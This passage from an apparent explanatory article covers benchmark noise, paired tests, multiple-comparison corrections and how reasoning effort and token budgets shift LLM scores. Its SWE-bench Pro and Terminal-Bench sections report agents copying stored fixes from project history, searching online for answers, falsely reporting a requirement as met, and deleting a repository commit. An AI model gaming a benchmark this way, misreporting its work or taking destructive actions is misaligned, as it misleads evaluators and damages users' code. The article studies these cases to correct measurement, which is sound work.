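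For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, $w/b$ is 0.34, so any correlation above 0.66 is enough. At a correlation of 0.8, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a gap by 39%, compared with 14% for one model's score.

The formula also explains why Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of 15 pairs of neighbouring models. It gives a standard error of 3.1 points for a gap, using their median values of $b$ and $w$, five runs, 99 problems and an assumed correlation of 0.8. A gap must therefore exceed about six points to separate two models, as it did in the three pairs they could separate. They needed more problems rather than more runs, because five runs had already removed most of the run noise.

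Some of the disagreement comes from how each group ran its tests. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.3, whereas Wang found that run noise usually dominates at 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a programming benchmark, Wang found that question noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. The benchmarks also differ, since few of the LeetCode problems were of intermediate difficulty.

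The similarity of the models matters at least as much. In Wang's most striking case, which compares two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run noise. Averaging 36 answers per task, rather than using one, would cut the total standard error of the gap to about a quarter. Extra runs therefore help a developer comparing two versions of one model a great deal, but probably help a buyer comparing models from different companies less, because those models' strengths overlap less.

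When new questions cost money to write and check, the best number of runs depends on the price. Zhou and colleagues derive it for one model's score. If a new question costs $c_q$ and an attempt costs $c_a$, the most precise way to spend a fixed budget is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{w}{b}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}.$$

Applying the same reasoning to a gap between two models, which both have to attempt every question, gives

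$$R = \sqrt{\frac{w}{b(1-\rho)}\cdot\frac{c_q}{2c_a}}.$$

If a question costs ten times as much as an attempt, the values for Models A and B imply that the best number of runs is two for measuring a single score and about three per model for measuring the gap. So three runs can be a sensible choice, though few testers seem to choose it for this reason. If suitable questions already exist and cost nothing, one run on as many of them as possible is best.

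### How many runs a given gap needs

When planning an experiment, a tester needs to know how large a true gap the test would probably detect. The probability of detecting a true gap is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly at the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about half of the measured gaps would fall below it, because they scatter around the true gap.

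With three runs each of A and B on 200 questions, the true gap must be 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it if the comparison is meant to cover new questions, or 4.0 points if it covers only these 200. If B's true lead is three points, the chance of a significant result is 27% for new questions and 56% for the fixed set. A nonsignificant result is therefore poor evidence that two models are equal. Significant results tend to overestimate the true lead, because a measured lead must exceed 4.4 points to be significant for new questions.

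Bjarnason and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many runs of SWE-bench Verified a comparison needs. If run scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true gap is $\Delta$, each agent needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Their median standard deviation was 1.5 points. For a gap of two points, $n = 2 \times 2.1^2 = 8.8$, or nine runs per agent. For a gap of one point, $n = 2 \times 4.2^2 = 35.3$, or 36 runs. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Turning the formula round gives the smallest gap that a given number of runs would detect 80% of the time:

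| Runs per agent | Detectable gap on the same 500 tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 1.0 |

At the earlier figure of five dollars per attempt, nine runs of two agents cost 45,000 dollars and 36 runs cost 180,000. The calculation also assumes that the tester already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same runs raises the number needed from nine to about ten.

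These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because $\sigma$ measures variation between runs, not question noise. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a $w$ of about 0.11, and for an agent that solves about a third of the tasks, $b$ is then also about 0.11. If two such agents had a correlation of 0.8, no number of runs on 500 tasks could reliably detect a gap below 2.6 points for new tasks.

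Miller's formula includes both kinds of noise and gives the number of questions:

$$N = \frac{2.80^2\,\bigl(2b(1-\rho) + 2w/R\bigr)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Miller applies a slightly more general version to two models with no run noise, success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and finds that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, which seems to be a slip, since those assumptions give $2 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{12}$ and therefore about 727 questions. The advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since most models have run noise. Detecting a three-point gap between Models A and B takes about 870 questions with three runs each and about 1,570 with one.

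Kotawala applied the 2.80 threshold to published rankings. Eleven of the 40 leaderboard pairs fell short of it, as did four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, even though that benchmark has 12,032 questions. Grouping the questions by subject raised that last count from four to six. The threshold is stricter than ordinary statistical significance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Google's gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by one common test and 0.054 by another. By Kotawala's measure, the benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

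A benchmark's makers can publish this calculation themselves. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 questions in twelve languages, reports that its five best systems give different results on an average of only 3.6% of questions. The benchmark can detect a gap of 3.6 points between them at a stricter significance level of 1%, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 questions, too few to detect even a much larger gap, and *PolyRoute* publishes no rankings by language.

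### Overlapping intervals

The common practice of checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test of the gap between them. Model A's interval for new questions is 70 ± 5.7 points, and B's would be about as wide, so the intervals would overlap until the gap reached about 11.4 points. The unpaired test can resolve a gap of 8.1 points, and the paired test a gap of 4.4. If B led by five points, the paired test would resolve the gap even though the intervals overlapped across most of their width.

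Intervals that cover only run noise can lead to the same mistake. Here they are 70 ± 2.0 for Model A and 73 ± 2.0 for Model B. They overlap between 71 and 72, even though the three-point gap is large enough to distinguish from run noise on these 200 questions.

When a table gives only the intervals, a reader can estimate how large a gap must be to count as real by squaring the two half-widths, adding them and taking the square root. Wang notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives some scores intervals of about seven points on each side. Two such scores would have to differ by about ten points, and many of the report's comparisons show smaller gaps. A paired test might well settle some of them, but it requires the results for each question. A single error bar per model can't replace those results, because the noise in a gap depends on the pair of models.

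Wang argues that the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper are too narrow for judging how the agents would do on other tasks, because they account only for variation between repeated runs.

### Many comparisons in one table

A table of eight models contains 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average. A reader who scans the table for the most interesting gap is also comparing all 28 pairs, even without running any tests.

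A common remedy is Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 28 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of at least one false discovery in the whole table below 5%. To meet the first threshold, 0.0018, a gap must be about 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.96. On the fixed set of 200 questions, that is 4.4 points. Model B's three-point lead has a p-value of 0.034, which is low enough if the tester planned to compare only A and B, but not if someone picked them out of a table of eight models.

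The correction can change a ranking even on a large benchmark. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, compared nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.3-point lead over Llama 3 8B, which would have been significant without the correction. The comparison used only published averages, so a paired test might have separated more of the models.

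Testing more settings also means making more comparisons. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares all 78 pairs of its model configurations. Under the strictest level of Holm's correction, 80% power requires a gap of 4.26 standard errors, compared with 2.80 without correction. Detecting the same size of gap with the same power would take 2.3 times as many tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes fitting one statistical model to all the systems' answers at once, and shows that Miller's paired test is the special case with two systems.

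With enough data, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, for example two points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it. Wang warns that even a large gap in average accuracy may not matter in use. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering any true-or-false question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If users can ask each question many times and take the majority answer, both models will almost always be right.

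### Favourable runs

Even when a gap is real, a single run of each model can rank them in the wrong order. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies (different ways of prompting a model to work through a problem) 30 times each on six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of single-run comparisons. In a similar test of 12 models, the best model beat the second-best in 88%.

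If the run scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a 77% win rate means the true gap is about one standard deviation of the scores. The averages over all 30 runs would then differ by about four standard errors, leaving little doubt about which strategy is better on these questions. Averages of three runs would rank the two correctly about 90% of the time, so three runs are fairly good for choosing between two candidates but much weaker for proving that the choice was right.

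Chance is more likely to pass for a real gap when someone can choose which runs to report. Model A's score on 200 questions has a standard deviation of 1.7 points between single runs. On average, the best of three runs is 1.5 points above the true score, the best of five is 2.0 points above it, and the best of ten is 2.7 points above it. If a developer compared its model's best run out of ten with the average of an equally good rival, its model would appear to lead by almost as much as B leads A.

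On a small benchmark, two sets of runs from the same model can differ enough to look like a large gain. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 64 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The runs averaged 31.2% and ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%. The first three averaged 24.4%, while runs 16 to 18 averaged 38.9%. Someone who presented these two sets as different models, each with the customary three runs, would report a gain of 14.5 points. The best runs also matched some of the worst runs of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which averaged 54.4%.

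Even an honest developer who tries several versions of a training method, tests each once and publishes the highest score has selected at least partly for luck. The developer can correct for this by running the chosen version again and reporting only the new runs.

Sun, Lin and colleagues argue that developers should report a model's stable performance instead of its peak. They calculate how many runs it takes to estimate that performance to within one point, at 90% confidence. The four DeepSeek models they tested needed between 73 and 116 runs on AIME 2024, and between 14 and 28 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

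Some gains in the same experiments would not average out, however many runs were done. Copies of the AIME problems differ in how they describe the diagrams, and switching between copies moved scores by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, moving the correct answer or reordering the options changed scores by more than five points in most cases. Models did best when the correct answer always came first, which is how some evaluation programs arrange the options by default. A model tested with such a program could appear to beat a rival tested with shuffled options. Sun, Lin and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports an improvement to rerun the older model under the same conditions instead of copying its published score.

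## How reasoning effort and token limits change one model's score

Changing the effort level can move a score much further than reordering the answer options. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4% on FrontierBench at xhigh effort, and Anthropic measured 39% at high and 25% at low. If each score averages five attempts per task, and run noise is as large as for the coding agents above ($w$ about 0.11), each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points on these tasks. On that basis, chance cannot plausibly explain the 19-point difference between low and xhigh.

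### What the effort setting does

The effort level is an input to the model, like the prompt. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that Anthropic's software sends the level with each request, and that the model learned during training how to behave at each level. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are the same at every level. At a higher level, the model works more thoroughly and needs to be more certain before it treats a task as finished.

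On an exam question, higher effort mostly means more reasoning before the answer. On an agentic task, higher effort also leads Claude to read more files, run more tests, double-check more of its work and get further through the task before returning to the user.

Developers implement the reasoning effort setting in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions, while Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. Most of these methods teach a model to work for longer or shorter, but none guarantees that a model will solve every problem at a higher effort level that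 it solves at a lower one.

OpenAI says that, at every reasoning effort level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and reason more on complex ones.

### What a hard limit does

When a response reaches a hard limit on output tokens, the provider's software cuts it off, even in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI returns such a response with the status "incomplete". If the benchmark harness finds no answer in the response, it normally records a failure. OpenAI advises developers who are new to its reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

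Since higher effort produces longer responses, it also makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose that Model A, with no limit, would score 70% at medium effort and 74% at high. The tester sets a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. At medium effort, 1% of the answers that would have been correct run past the limit, and at high effort 8% do. The measured scores are then

$$0.70 \times 0.99 = 69.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.74 \times 0.92 = 68.1\%.$$

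Model A appears to get slightly worse with more effort, although without the limit it would have gained four points.

Anthropic ran into a token limit when it tested Opus 5 at max effort on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote four solutions to each of six problems, with a limit of 256,000 tokens. One of the 24 attempts used up the limit, so Anthropic replaced it with a new attempt at lower effort. A panel of judging models then accepted all 24 solutions. Under the usual rule, which counts a cut-off attempt as a failure, the score would have been 23 out of 24.

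Agent benchmarks often also limit calls, time or money. Sun and colleagues limited each attempt at SWE-bench Pro to 250 model calls and five dollars. Following the benchmark's rules, they counted a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than five dollars. Such a rule can only lower the scores of the more expensive settings, so part of the apparent effect of reasoning effort may come from the cost limit.

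### Eight models at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues ran four closed and four open-weight models at most of the reasoning-effort levels each one offers, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed for each model and benchmark. They left out max effort for the closed models because it cost too much. They ran each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 ten times and each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond four times. On the agent benchmarks, they ran the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro once per level.

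The table gives average scores at the lowest and highest effort levels tested with reasoning on. SWE-bench Pro comes later because its scores need a correction.

| Model | Levels | AIME 2026 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, xhigh | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low, xhigh | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 |
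| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, xhigh | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 86.3 → 90.7 | 89.4 → 91.9 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Inkling | low, max | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | low, max | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low, max | 96.3 → 95.3 | 89.8 → 89.9 (at high) | 56.2 → 69.7 |

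More reasoning effort usually raised scores. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each gained 25 points on AIME. With ten attempts per problem, the standard error of such a gain on these problems is at most about four points. Models that already scored above 95% at low effort had little room to improve.

The Terminal-Bench results are much noisier because they come from single runs. With $w$ at about 0.11, the difference between two single runs on 89 tasks has a standard error of about five points. Luna, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 13 to 21 points, which is too much to explain easily by chance. Sol and Inkling gained only about one standard error, and Kimi K3 lost about as much, so these runs don't show whether more effort helped those three models.

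Inkling scored highest on Terminal-Bench with reasoning switched off, at 42.7%. With reasoning on, it scored between 29.2% and 37.1%. The largest gap between the scores with and without reasoning is 2.7 standard errors, which would be convincing if the comparison had been planned in advance. It is less convincing here because this is the most striking reversal among eight models, each tested at up to five reasoning levels.

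### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model's total score can rise with reasoning effort even when the model fails some tasks that it solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, the number of questions it solved at least once rose by 16. It solved 21 new questions but failed all four attempts at five that it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

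A model sometimes solves fewer tasks at a higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

If Sol were equally good at both effort levels, chance alone would produce a split of eight to five or a more uneven one, in either direction, 58% of the time. The five questions Inkling lost are not much stronger evidence, despite the four attempts. A model with a 25% chance of success on a question fails four times in a row 32% of the time, so it can solve the question once at low effort and never at medium effort without being worse at it.

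To check the single-run results, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks (not the model DeepSWE-preview). Five of their eight models had four attempts per task at each reasoning effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model had solved it at the lower level but failed all four attempts at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Between high and xhigh, Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 solved tasks to 85.

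That split is also compatible with chance (p = 0.36). Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and they call them observed reversals rather than systematic decreases. Their evidence therefore supports only the claim that an agent run once at high effort will sometimes fail a task it would have solved at low effort, and that it might well succeed on a second run at high effort.

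The DeepSWE data give much better evidence on the averages. The next table shows the share of tasks each model solves when it may try again after a failure, with the average cost per task in brackets. For GLM-5.2, "low" means high effort and "top" means max. For the other models, "top" means xhigh.

| Model | Two tries at low | Low, then top | Two tries at top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
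| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

Luna solves almost none of the benchmark at low reasoning effort and most of it at xhigh, so a reader would learn very little about the model from a table that gives its score at one effort level without naming the level.

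For users who can check whether an answer is correct, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest after a failure, as in the table's middle column. They report that this matched or beat the top level for every model and benchmark. That result was almost inevitable, because they combined existing results and counted a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. The table compares the strategies more fairly by allowing two tries in every column. Two tries at the top level solve more tasks than starting low, but starting low costs less.

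### What the extra tokens pay for

Higher effort also costs more on tasks that don't need it. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of tasks that a model solved at every effort level. In the most extreme case, the average cost at the highest level was 42 times the cost at the lowest. More typically, going from low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench multiplied the cost by 2.5 for Sol and by three for Sonnet 5.

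These figures seem to conflict with Hallie's statement that Claude generally won't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher effort. A model may use fewer tokens on an easy task than on a hard one at the same effort level, as OpenAI says, and still use several times more on the easy task at xhigh than at low.

For an agent, much of the extra cost comes from text it has to read again. Each call to the model includes the history of the attempt so far. If every call adds $h$ tokens to that history, an attempt with $n$ calls processes roughly

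$$h + 2h + \dots + nh \approx \frac{hn^2}{2}$$

input tokens, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the input. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, or 1.9 times. Input charges rose from 17 to 60 cents, or 3.5 times, close to the 3.7 that the formula predicts. The total cost per task went from 27 cents to 1.24 dollars.

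An agent can cost more with reasoning switched off. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every reasoning level, it made an average of 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning, because the additional input cost much more than the saving on reasoning tokens.

Models use some of the additional calls to check their work. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in 468 pairs of attempts, each with one attempt at a model's lowest effort level and one at its highest. From the lowest level to the highest, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both. The extra checks did not change the outcome in either group, but they may have on other tasks.

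An agent can also check the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task about DNA, Sol at xhigh effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test for that requirement. Sol passed the same task at low effort. In another task, which was to clean up a software repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level but failed at max effort because it rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved change) that the test required.

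### Gains from reading the answer

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can fix problems that human programmers have already fixed. The original test environment contains each project's history, which can include the fix. An agent that searches the history thoroughly enough can copy the solution.

Sun and colleagues found that Sol read the stored fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. On one task, Sol passed both without reasoning and at xhigh. Without reasoning, it solved the task from the description in 15 calls, for 19 cents. At xhigh, it wrote its own solution, then found the official one in the history, overwrote its file with it and confirmed that the two files matched, which took 27 calls and cost a dollar.

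To measure the gain without copying, Sun and colleagues deleted the history and blocked most internet access. At xhigh, Sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2% of tasks, without success. Its score at that level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower at their highest level in the corrected environment, by 11 to 30 points:

| Model (lowest → highest level) | Original environment (%) | Corrected environment (%) |
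|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 → 79.5 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 → 70.5 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 → 65.9 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 → 93.2 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 → 84.1 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

The correction reduces the average gain from effort across the eight models from 26 points to eight, removing about two-thirds of the apparent benefit on this benchmark. With 44 tasks and one attempt each, any single model's gain has a standard error of about seven points, so we can't conclude from the table that effort hurt Sonnet 5 or GLM-5.2. The standard error of the average gain is about 2.5 points.

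Copying may not explain all of the missing gain. Blocking internet access may also have kept agents from documentation they could legitimately have used, and failed searches for the answer used up calls and money. But the original scores at high effort clearly measured something other than programming ability, and the distortion was smaller at low effort.

### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), kept the effort setting fixed and varied the token budget. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions, and allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also analysed AISI's existing results on two sets of hacking tasks, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens,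 for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

A tester does not need a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each attempt continue to the full budget or an earlier stopping point, and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at a smaller budget of $t$ tokens is then

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{attempts that first succeeded within } t \text{ tokens}}{\text{all attempts}}.$$

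A curve drawn this way can level off but never fall, whereas scores at different effort levels can fall as effort rises. This method also assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have worked the same way until the harness stopped it. An agent told about the smaller budget might have submitted something earlier.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their largest budget with the score at the budget that published tests typically use:

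| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

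Where the typical budget is a range, they measured the gain from its upper end. This explains why their result seems to contradict AISI's own summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Most of that improvement evidently came before the upper end of the typical range. On Terminal-Bench, budgets of 1 million and 7 million tokens per task both count as typical, but the smaller one lowers the score a lot and the larger one only a little.

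When the agent received no feedback on its answers, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts ran out of tokens even with a budget of 10 million, compared with 7.9% of attempts on SWE-bench Pro and none on HealthBench. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. A model giving medical advice in a conversation can't check its answers this way.

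The gains on Humanity's Last Exam partly reflect an unusually generous scoring rule. Ordinary tests accept one answer, but McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was correct, even when the model received no feedback. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising for about a dozen submissions, so some of the extra tokens went to more guesses rather than better reasoning. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

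The FrontierMath figure has a different weakness. It rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

### Newer models gain more

Newer models generally benefited more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors as the budget grew. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not and were more consistent on the tasks they could solve, but they did not always need fewer tokens. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

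A small token budget therefore lowers a new model's score more than an old one's, especially on long tasks. For hacking and programming tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week of work. As a fixed budget shrinks, the longest tasks become impossible first. No model completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

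Token limits can change estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double it about every three months.

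The 60% applies only to hacking tasks, which are among the tasks that benefit most from extra tokens. On a benchmark like HealthBench, the token budget would barely affect the trend.

### When more effort lowers the score

Noise explains many of the reversals in the study by Sun and colleagues, but more effort can also lower a score for identifiable reasons. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of 150 programming tasks. The model scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks and 63.6% on the full set.

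Anthropic says that the score declined above high effort because Opus 5 made more changes than the task required, such as tidying nearby code. FrontierCode is designed to penalise this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a project's maintainer reject it in review, and the score also reflects code quality. When Anthropic added a short instruction to stay within the task's scope, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. The scores it published come from runs without this instruction.

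The prompt experiment makes this case stronger than a falling curve alone would, because Anthropic predicted what would remove the decline, tried it and largely succeeded. The result also shows that the decline depends on the combination of effort, prompt and marking rule. A benchmark that only ran the tests and ignored unnecessary edits might have shown no decline.

The next model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have followed the same pattern. According to LLM Reference, which copies Cognition's data, its best FrontierCode score was at medium effort (54.6% in October 2026), while GPT-6 Astra's was at max. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, like Cognition's headline scores, charts each model only at its best effort level, which hides these differences.

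Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business, is another example. Anthropic first reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model did best at max effort, then corrected this to high effort two days after publication. A test run only at the highest setting would have missed the model's best result.

High reasoning effort can also cause grading errors. In earlier tests on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic asked models to put their final report between two tags so that the harness could find it. At high effort, models occasionally omitted the tags, and the harness marked complete reports as empty. The scores recovered when Anthropic had the models write their reports to a file instead. Without that check, the lower scores could easily have been mistaken for a harmful effect of reasoning too long.

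On some benchmarks, extra effort hardly changes the score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the same score, 97.5%, at high and max effort on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max. Anthropic says that gains above high effort for Claude Fable 5.2 are "uneven and depend on the task", and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. It recommends that users test several levels on their own tasks. Testers cannot use the effect of effort on one benchmark to adjust a score on another.

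### What more runs measure

At setting $s$, which includes the effort level, the output limit and the token budget, a model would average a score of $\mu(s)$ over unlimited runs of a fixed set of questions. The average of $R$ runs on $N$ questions is $\mu(s)$ plus a random error, whose typical size is still $\sqrt{w/(RN)}$. As the tester adds runs, this error shrinks and the average approaches $\mu(s)$, which changes with the effort level but not with the number of runs.

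Take Model A again, with 200 questions and an output limit high enough to make no difference. Its expected score is 70% at medium effort and 74% at high, and $w$ is 0.06 at both. The 95% intervals for these 200 questions, with $w$ known, would typically be:

| Runs at each level | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.0% to 72.0% | 72.0% to 76.0% |
| 10 | 68.9% to 71.1% | 72.9% to 75.1% |
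| 100 | 69.7% to 70.3% | 73.7% to 74.3% |

A tester who repeats runs only at medium effort estimates Model A's medium-effort score more and more precisely. The interval after 100 runs is accurate for that setting, but anyone who reads it as the limit of what the model can do will underestimate that limit by four points. Adding questions doesn't correct the error, because the model attempts them at medium effort too.

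Measuring how much the score shifts between medium and high effort requires running the model at both levels. Six runs at medium effort give a standard error of 0.7 points for that score but don't show how the model scores at high effort. Three runs at each level give a standard error of 1.0 point for each score and 1.4 points for the difference, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point shift on these questions.

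## Matching settings between models: defaults, effort labels and equal compute

Running Model A at medium and high effort shows how much its score changes. To compare it with Model B, the tester also has to decide which of A's effort levels to pair with which of B's.

Suppose that A's default is medium effort and B's is high, so the published scores, 70.0% for A and 73.0% for B, compare A at medium with B at high. Suppose also that A gains 4.5 points at high effort, which is slightly more than in the earlier example and equals the median gain in one of the studies below. With both models at high effort, A leads by 74.5% to 73.0%.

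More runs would confirm both rankings, so they would not settle which one is right. With three runs per model on these 200 questions, the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, so B's lead at default settings is significant but A's 1.5-point lead at high effort is not. With about 11 runs per model, both leads would be significant.

### What the defaults are

OpenAI lowered its default reasoning effort and later raised it again. According to Microsoft's developer reference *ReasoningEffort type*, every OpenAI reasoning model before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium. OpenAI set GPT-5.1's default to none (no reasoning before the answer) to suit work that needs fast replies, and recommended low or medium for more complex tasks. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also default to none, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, but OpenAI returned to medium with GPT-5.5.

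Default effort levels can also differ between models of the same generation. The default is "none" for the small model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 mini*) and "medium" for the expensive one (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Pro*).

Anthropic sets the default effort to high on most Claude models and to medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A tester who keeps the defaults therefore runs Opus 5.5 one level lower than Opus 5. Google's defaults also vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview defaulted to high when Anthropic tested it, but Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) found in *ENGTRACE* that the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned no reasoning tokens at its default.

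| Models | Effort if the developer sets none |
|---|---|
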